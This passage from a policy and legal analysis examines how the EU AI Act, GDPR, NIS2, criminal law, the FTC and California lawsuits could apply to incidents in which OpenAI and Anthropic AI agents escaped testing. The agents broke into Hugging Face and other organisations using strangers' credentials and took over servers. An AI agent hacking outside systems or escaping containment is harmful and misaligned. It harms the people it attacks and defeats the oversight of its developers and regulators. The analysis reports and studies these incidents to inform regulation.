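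The signature is still useful evidence for the Commission. Either company would find it hard to claim that it was surprised by the idea of managing risks before release, which could matter if the Commission has to prove negligence. The signature also gives officials something to discuss with the companies without first resolving the dispute about scope.

### Three test cases

The competing positions give different answers in three situations close to those of the summer.

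| Situation | Scannell | Commission official | Guidelines of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model escapes and harms an EU company | Outside the Act | Enforceable if the escape affects the EU market | Inside the Act, at least if the company later releases the model |
| A company tests a released model internally and it stays in the test environment | Not addressed, since his argument concerns tests before release | No enforcement | Inside the Act |
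| A model escapes but has no effect in the EU | Outside the Act if the model is unreleased | No enforcement | Inside the Act if the model poses a possible systemic risk in the EU |

The hardest case for the Commission is an unreleased model that harms an EU company. Under the wording of Article 3(63), the developer would probably win if it had never meant to sell the model. The Commission's chances improve if the developer later releases the model, or if the model shares its pre-training run with a product on sale.

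The official's test could also exclude more victims than it seems to, because harm to one company, or to a site like the wiki in Graz, is not the same as an impact on the EU market.

When a model under internal test has already been released, the Commission has the better argument on almost every point. The duties apply because the model is on the market, and they include evaluating it, so the AI Office can legitimately examine the quality of the tests. An escape would strengthen the Commission's case but is not necessary. In this situation, the official's promise not to enforce during testing is a policy choice, not a requirement of the Act.

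The dispute would instead be about what the Act requires of such tests. Article 55 sets no specific standard for them, so a company that had taken reasonable care could lose control of a model without breaking the law.

If all the organisations Opus 4.7 attacked, and all their users, turned out to be American, the Commission would have to leave the matter alone under the official's test. The Act's text is more favourable to the Commission if the model was on the EU market, because Article 55(1)(b) covers "possible" systemic risks, and a model that breaks into an American company could do the same to a European one.

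The duty to report might also apply, since the Act's definition of a serious incident does not generally limit where the harm must occur. The exception is an infringement of EU law, which counts only if that law applies to the incident. If the model was unreleased and had no effect in the EU, the Commission would have very little basis for applying the Act.

These answers suggest that the AI Office should separate the models in each incident before deciding anything. A decision about GPT-5.6 Sol would be much easier to defend than one about the Hugging Face attack as a whole. But it would concern the model that did less of the damage, and OpenAI could argue that most of the evidence was about something else.

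### Who would decide

The Commission decides first whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested, because it chooses which requests to send and whether to open proceedings. It can apply its own reading of the Act until a court disagrees. Companies usually have to accept that reading for some time, since a case can reach the courts only after the Commission has taken a binding decision. A fine counts as a binding decision, but a simple request that a company may decline without penalty probably does not.

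OpenAI or Anthropic would challenge such a decision before the EU's General Court, and the losing side could appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. If one of the victims sued in an EU country and the outcome depended on the AI Act, the national court could also ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act.

EU judges consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording, which could help either side. The Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and an exemption for the most dangerous tests fits that aim poorly. But it also aims to promote innovation, and recital 25 states that the Act "should not undermine research and development activity". EU law also requires penalties to have a clear legal basis. A company facing a fine could argue that the rule was unclear, because the Commission's own officials have described the limits of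 the exemption in different ways.

The Commission could make its position clearer without waiting for a judgment. Küsters suggests using the Code of Practice or new guidance on Article 55 to explain how companies should report incidents that happen before release. This would help companies that want to comply, but it would not bind a company that refused, and it could not change the definition in Article 3(63).

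Only the EU's legislators could do that. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The powers he listed include restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", a phrase that excludes the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. He wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies, but not a ban on research.

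## What other laws and authorities could do about the same incidents

Laws against computer intrusion and the exposure of personal data can apply to the attack on Hugging Face even though the prototype that led it was never on the EU market. In the EU, the main ones are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the cybersecurity directive NIS2 and national computer-crime laws. As of early December 2026, no EU or national authority is known to have used any of them over the incidents. Some may have inquired privately, since authorities rarely publish the breach notifications they receive. The public action has come from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating both companies and OpenAI faces two lawsuits in California over the Hugging Face attack.

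### Data protection law

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition doesn't require intent, so a break-in by an agent counts. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.7's attack, which exposed users' email addresses and chats.

But the duties that follow fall mainly on the victim. Article 33 gives the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify its national data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must also have had appropriate security. It risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing in either duty. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful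 attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must show it was adequate.

A data protection authority would therefore start with Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. If Hugging Face recognised the breach on Monday 13 July, its 72 hours to notify an authority ended on 16 July, the day it announced the attack. It is not publicly known whether it did notify one, and it may not have needed to, since the agents read little customer data. At least two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, so their 72 hours would have started then.

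To act against OpenAI or Anthropic, an authority could argue that the company became the controller of any personal data its agents copied, and that it processed the data without a legal basis. This carries a higher maximum fine, €20 million or 4% of turnover. The company would reply that it never decided to collect the data. That defence weakens once staff find strangers' email addresses in a transcript, because from then on the company knowingly holds them. The Court of Justice also allows fines for negligent infringements, even if the company's management did not know about them.

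The GDPR's territorial scope is the harder problem. The regulation applies to processing of personal data connected with a company's establishment in the EU, with offering goods or services to people there, or with monitoring their behaviour there. A hacking test run from California does not easily fit any of these categories, although both companies have offices in Dublin.

### The NIS2 cybersecurity rules

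NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires organisations in listed sectors to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is any event that compromises data or services, whatever the cause, so here too an authority does not have to prove intent. The directive works through national laws, which several countries, including France, failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline.

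The list of sectors includes cloud computing but not AI development as such. Hugging Face might qualify as a cloud provider because it rents out computing power to run models. In that case, the victim would again be the one required to report the incident and defend its security.

The directive would apply only if OpenAI were itself covered, perhaps as a cloud provider or as a research organisation, a category that includes companies whose primary goal is applied research for commercial use. In that case, it would fit the facts rather well. The agents' takeover of Artifactory in June was an incident on OpenAI's own network, and Article 21 requires measures to minimise the impact of incidents on an organisation's customers "and on other services", which arguably include Hugging Face. However, national authorities mostly supervise organisations established in their own country, and OpenAI ran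 its research network from the United States.

### Computer crime and the problem of intent

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access an information system without right, at least where the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Illegally deleting data is a separate offence. A prosecutor would have a strong case against a person who, like OpenAI's agents, used strangers' credentials and exploited flaws to take over servers.

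An agent cannot be a defendant, so the prosecutor has to find a person with the necessary intent. The directive's preamble excludes acts committed "without criminal intent", such as those of a person who doesn't know that the access is unauthorised. Anthropic's staff believed that their tests had no internet connection. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack the targets in ExploitGym, not another company. The preamble also excludes commissioned security tests, but Hugging Face had not commissioned one.

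Some countries define intent more broadly. In Germany, a person who recognises that an offence may result and accepts this can be guilty of it. A prosecutor there could point out that OpenAI's staff learned on 27 June that agents were breaking into other systems and let the run continue, and that the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. But staff had repaired Artifactory before the restart and probably thought they had fixed the problem. If so, they were careless rather than willing to accept an attack, and carelessness is not enough for an offence under the directive.

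The directive also makes companies liable for offences committed for their benefit, including when poor supervision by a senior person allows someone under the company's authority to commit one. The description of poor supervision seems to fit OpenAI in June and July, but the directive still requires a person to have committed the offence. OpenAI also gained nothing obvious from the attack, which did not even raise its agents' test scores.

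A country can prosecute if an attacked system is on its territory. The wiki in Graz is the only known victim that clearly meets this condition. Anyone could edit the site, so the agents may not have had to get past any security measure to post there, but taking control of it would require doing so.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC, which enforces the US federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). On 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person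 familiar with the investigation who said each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. A deception case would suit these incidents better than an unfairness case about the attacks themselves, because the FTC would not have to prove that anyone intended to mislead. In an unfairness case, it would have to prove substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid, and most of the known victims were companies and other organisations.

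The latest known step came on 26 October, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demand to Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) and said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, without naming the companies. Anthropic was pitching its stock-market listing to investors that day, and it has warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. OpenAI has promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC is not known to have sued or settled with either company over the incidents.

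### The nonprofit's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law (Penal Code section 502) by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing someone or something else to do so. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

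LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a company that developed or used an AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section only removes a defence, so LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The EU's computer-crime directive has no equivalent provision.

The most striking evidence is the agents' written reasoning, in which one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". But a court would have to decide whether what an agent wrote can count as something OpenAI knew. LASST would be safer relying on what the staff knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes that knowledge as central to the case, which alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. However, staff apparently did not know about the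 Hugging Face intrusion before 20 July, though they knew about the earlier ones.

LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. The computer crime law lets the owner of an attacked computer sue, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" but said the company was not taking action. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public on the attack. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat to its mission as such a loss, unless the time went into preparing the lawsuit.

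The suit asks for court orders, not damages. One of them would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether itself or through its agents. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the attack a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling is known as of early December.

### California's own lawsuit

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November the state filed a broader case against OpenAI in the same court as LASST.

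Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety. In the complaint, quoted by Lecher (2026) in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He bases the case on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that harms the community. He does not need to prove that OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face. His theory fits an unintended attack much better than computer crime does, because it concerns OpenAI's decisions about testing. The warning signs of May and June are direct evidence for it.

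The state wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them, Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation:

| If the court counted | Number | Penalty for one defendant |
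|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | About $1.75 million |
| Each recovered action in that attack | About 17,600 | About $44 million |

All three are far below the roughly $392 million the Commission could impose in 2026. Counting misleading statements by the number of people who received them could produce a much larger sum.

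Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards.

### How these routes compare with the AI Act

| Route | What it can compel | What it can impose | Must the model be on the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Documents, answers and access to the model | Risk reduction, limits on sale, fines of up to 3% of turnover | Mostly, though the Commission disputes how far |
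| GDPR | Information and access to premises | Orders, bans on processing, fines of up to 4% of turnover | No |
| NIS2 | Information, inspections and audits | Orders and fines, with a maximum of at least 2% of turnover for the most important organisations | No |
| National computer-crime law | Searches, seizures and questioning | Prison for individuals, fines and other penalties for companies | No |
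| FTC investigation | Documents and testimony | Binding terms through a settlement or further proceedings | No, but the practice must affect consumers |
| LASST's lawsuit | Documents and testimony, under court rules | Court orders | No |
| California's lawsuit | Documents and testimony, under court rules | Court orders, repayment and civil penalties | No |

The AI Office has the best tools for studying a model, because it can demand the weights and test the model itself. Unlike the FTC, it cannot question staff under oath, and staff decisions matter a great deal in OpenAI's case. But the FTC has weaker enforcement powers. If a company refuses a demand, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

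The California cases are the most promising option for the research prototype, because they aren't affected by the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption or by the prototype's absence from the market. A court order could also govern how OpenAI tests its models, which the Commission could do only after evaluating a model and finding serious concern. But a California court would be protecting Californians, and neither case requires OpenAI to establish what happened to customers in the EU.

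*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the state's subpoena largely with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The AI Office has also asked how many incidents there were, so it can compare OpenAI's answer with the number given to California. If the AI Office receives a much lower number, OpenAI would need to explain the difference, although the two authorities may define an incident differently.

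## November and December 2026: the replies, the planned investigations and the AI Office's capacity

By early December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the AI Office. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were still assessing the replies. Nobody has published the replies, so it is unclear what the companies admitted, exactly when they answered, or whether either disputed that the AI Act applies.

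Both companies had already answered similar questions from American politicians. On 10 August, dozens of members of Congress, led by Rep. Greg Casar, demanded more information about the incidents, and by 2 September both had responded. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the responses. Casar called OpenAI's "insufficient", partly because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. OpenAI could decline because a letter from individual members of Congress is not a subpoena. The AI Office can demand such logs under Article 91.

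### The Scientific Panel's questions

The European Commission reports that the Scientific Panel has contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic since its special meeting on 9 October. The news agency dpa reported on 9 October that the Commission had already demanded information from the two companies. The simplest explanation is that the AI Office sent a first round of questions by that date and a second round later, with the panel's additions. If so, it may have sent the second round because the first answers left gaps, or only because the experts thought of questions the officials had not.

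The AI Office asked about all instances in which models "breached containment", which is more precise than asking about incidents. An agent can disobey without leaving its test environment, so OpenAI could truthfully give a lower number than the 80 or more losses of control it reported to California. Anthropic's models went online through a connection that nobody had closed, so a lawyer reading the phrase literally might argue that there was no containment to breach. Anthropic would be unwise to rely on that argument, because an answer that left out its best-known incidents could look misleading.

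At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions. Members then discussed their priorities, including cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission had appointed them only in June, so for now they can offer the AI Office their existing expertise but little new research.

The AI Board paid the incidents less attention. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), they came up on 18 November as part of a general review of developments in AI. The AI Office must consult the board before evaluating a model. The board next meets in early March, so the AI Office would have to consult its members some other way before any earlier evaluation.

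### Bloomberg's report of 4 December

On 4 December, Bloomberg's Gian Volpicelli reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. His unnamed sources expected the proceedings to open as early as December but said the decision could slip to January. The Commission had announced nothing as of early December.

The spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests so far. That is compatible with the report, because officials can prepare a case while they read the answers. Good answers could still change the plan, but officials who expected the replies to end the matter would have had little reason to prepare proceedings.

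Once it opened proceedings, the Commission would probably have to choose among the legal theories that officials have so far floated anonymously.

### How fast the Commission has moved

The table counts from 11 July, when OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

| Date | Step | Days since 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 July 2026 | OpenAI informs the Commission, if an official's account covers this case | Up to 10 |
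| 31 July | Officials confirm that they are in talks with both companies | 20 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 22 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to the industry | 44 |
| By 9 October | The Commission demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to 90 |
| By 4 December | Both companies have replied | Up to 146 |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Proceedings could open, according to Bloomberg | Up to 204 |

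Foo reported that an official told reporters on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission took up to ten weeks to follow up formally. It had no power to compel an answer for the first two days, and after that it seems to have relied on what the companies volunteered. If the August round left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office could have saved about six weeks by including them.

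California moved faster than the Commission, suing OpenAI on 16 November. But its attorney general only had to make allegations for a court to rule on, whereas the Commission decides its own cases and has to be ready to defend its decisions in court.

### The comparison with X

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. X, formerly Twitter, was the first company the Commission fined under the DSA.

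| Step | X, under the DSA | OpenAI and Anthropic, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| First known formal request | 12 October 2023 | By 9 October 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | Possibly December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | None yet |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 (€120 million) | None yet |

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X 67 days after its first information request. The same interval from 9 October 2026 ends on 15 December, so opening proceedings in January would be a few weeks slower than in the X case.

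X's fine took almost two more years. At that pace, any fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, by which time both companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times. A fine might not settle the matter either, since X challenged its fine in the EU's General Court.

Both cases started with events in the news. The Commission sent X its first request five days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and asked about illegal content and disinformation. But it eventually fined X for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks, a deficient register of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The illegal-content part of the case was still open at the time. A case against OpenAI could also end with a charge that is easier to prove than the original, such as a late incident report.

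The comparison is weaker on evidence. Anyone could buy a blue checkmark and see how little X verified, but officials cannot observe the July tests now, so they need the companies' records. The DSA also lets the Commission inspect a company's premises, but the AI Act's rules for model providers do not. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give it no power to make them attend.

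X was also clearly covered by the DSA, because the Commission had designated it a very large platform. OpenAI and Anthropic can contest whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models. That dispute could make their cases slower than X's, and a court might annul a fine that the Commission had spent years preparing.

On the other hand, the Commission starts with more information than it had about X. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of their failures, and Hugging Face has its own logs. A case limited to one question, such as when OpenAI learned of a particular incident and when it reported it, might take much less than two years.

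Christoph is more hopeful, arguing that the early DSA cases made platforms take the law more seriously even though none led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise affect how other developers run their tests, long before any fine.

### The AI Office's staff

The DSA team had more people than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases, according to Christoph. The AI Office has grown slowly. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June. More than a year later, it had a little over 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

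It missed that target too. In June 2026 Pisonero Hernández reported Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which a hacking case needs. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports slightly different figures from a Commission official, who told her at the end of July that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

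Those two teams, with 72 people in total, are the most likely to work on OpenAI and Anthropic. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the two units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office. McNeil wrote on 31 July that the office was "now expanding" by that number, but Soares reports that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If she is right, the new staff could not have helped assess the companies' replies in 2026.

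Pay, slow hiring and nationality rules all make it harder for the AI Office to recruit technical staff. Transformer found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job advertisements, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, can recruit most nationalities for many technical roles and employed about 250 people in August 2025. At least two AI Office staff had left for the institute that year.

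The office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser in 2025. Mätzler reports that it has since appointed one to support the testing and evaluation of models.

The workload has also grown. More than 30 companies received requests in August, and officials have to read their answers as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In July the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains.

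Even a much larger office could not check everything. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, which is more than 12 million for each of the 38 people in the safety team. Officials will have to rely on samples, AI tools or the companies' own searches, but Anthropic's first search missed a break-in.

### Help from contractors

The Commission has hired outside specialists to make up for some of this. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, it awarded contracts in late 2025 to METR, to EquiStamp, an American company that tests AI for weaknesses, and to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI developments. They are to help officials judge the risk of a "loss of control", in which AI models evade human oversight. The Commission awarded the contracts more than half a year before the Hugging Face attack, so it was already taking the risk seriously.

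METR knows these incidents better than almost any other outsider, because both companies brought it in to investigate them. The AI Office could use that knowledge, but METR obtained it by agreement with the companies and may not be free to share all of it. Its work for them could also count against it if the Commission needed an independent expert for an evaluation. METR's published findings may be the most useful thing it can offer, because officials can compare them with what the companies told them.

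### Whether the existing enforcement is enough

Virkkunen thinks the existing rules can deal with rogue AI. In the Reuters interview carried by Dunya News, she argued that the AI Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, and said that regulators were advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Her argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for OpenAI's research prototype, given the dispute over models in testing.

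Some critics complain that the response was slow. Digital SME said in July that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence". The next day, Commission officials confirmed that they were in talks with the companies, so the apparent silence was at least partly a lack of publicity.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". SaferAI and other groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The first six months end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would fall just within that period.

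The AI Office has met part of her request. It questioned the industry within 22 days of getting its powers, which was also the proactive start Christoph recommended in May. But if it left OpenAI and Anthropic out of that round, the companies with the most serious known incidents were the last to get formal questions.

Others think enforcement may be too weak even if it is fast. Christoph warned that if structured dialogues ended in "vague assurances without binding force", companies would conclude that the AI Office wanted to avoid confrontation. This is a risk here because both companies have already announced sensible changes, and the Commission could accept them as they stand. It would be better to make the changes binding, or at least to check that the companies have carried them out.

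Lawyers such as Barry Scannell object that the Commission is going beyond the Act, which in their view does not cover testing. Proceedings based mainly on the prototype would be vulnerable to this objection, and more staff and faster requests would not resolve it. Brando Benifei, by contrast, complains that the AI Office lacks the means and the political backing to use the powers it has.

So far the AI Office has revealed almost nothing about the incidents that the companies, their victims or outside researchers had not already made public. This is normal early in a case, when most of the work is confidential. But if the office eventually produces only a summary of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports, its critics will have a good argument that it lacks the means to supervise the two companies.

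### Pressure from Washington

The evidence of American pressure concerns EU enforcement against technology companies in general, not this case. Soares reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" when the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

In the X case, such anger had already had consequences for individuals. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

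None of this stopped the Commission from fining Google or questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. It could still affect the timing of proceedings or the size of a fine, but there is no good evidence that it has. The possible delay until January is weak evidence, because officials may need longer to assess the replies.

This case is also harder to portray as an attack on American business because the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies in October and California has sued OpenAI. Casar and his colleagues wanted the companies to be more transparent.

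Washington has more direct influence over access to the models themselves. In an earlier dispute over European access to Anthropic's Mythos, Anthropic said it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg reported that Washington had cited national security in blocking at least some of the company's attempts to widen access. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, but the AI Office can demand much more, including a model's weights and source code. If the US government refused to let a company hand them over, the company might have to choose between breaking an American order and risking a European fine.
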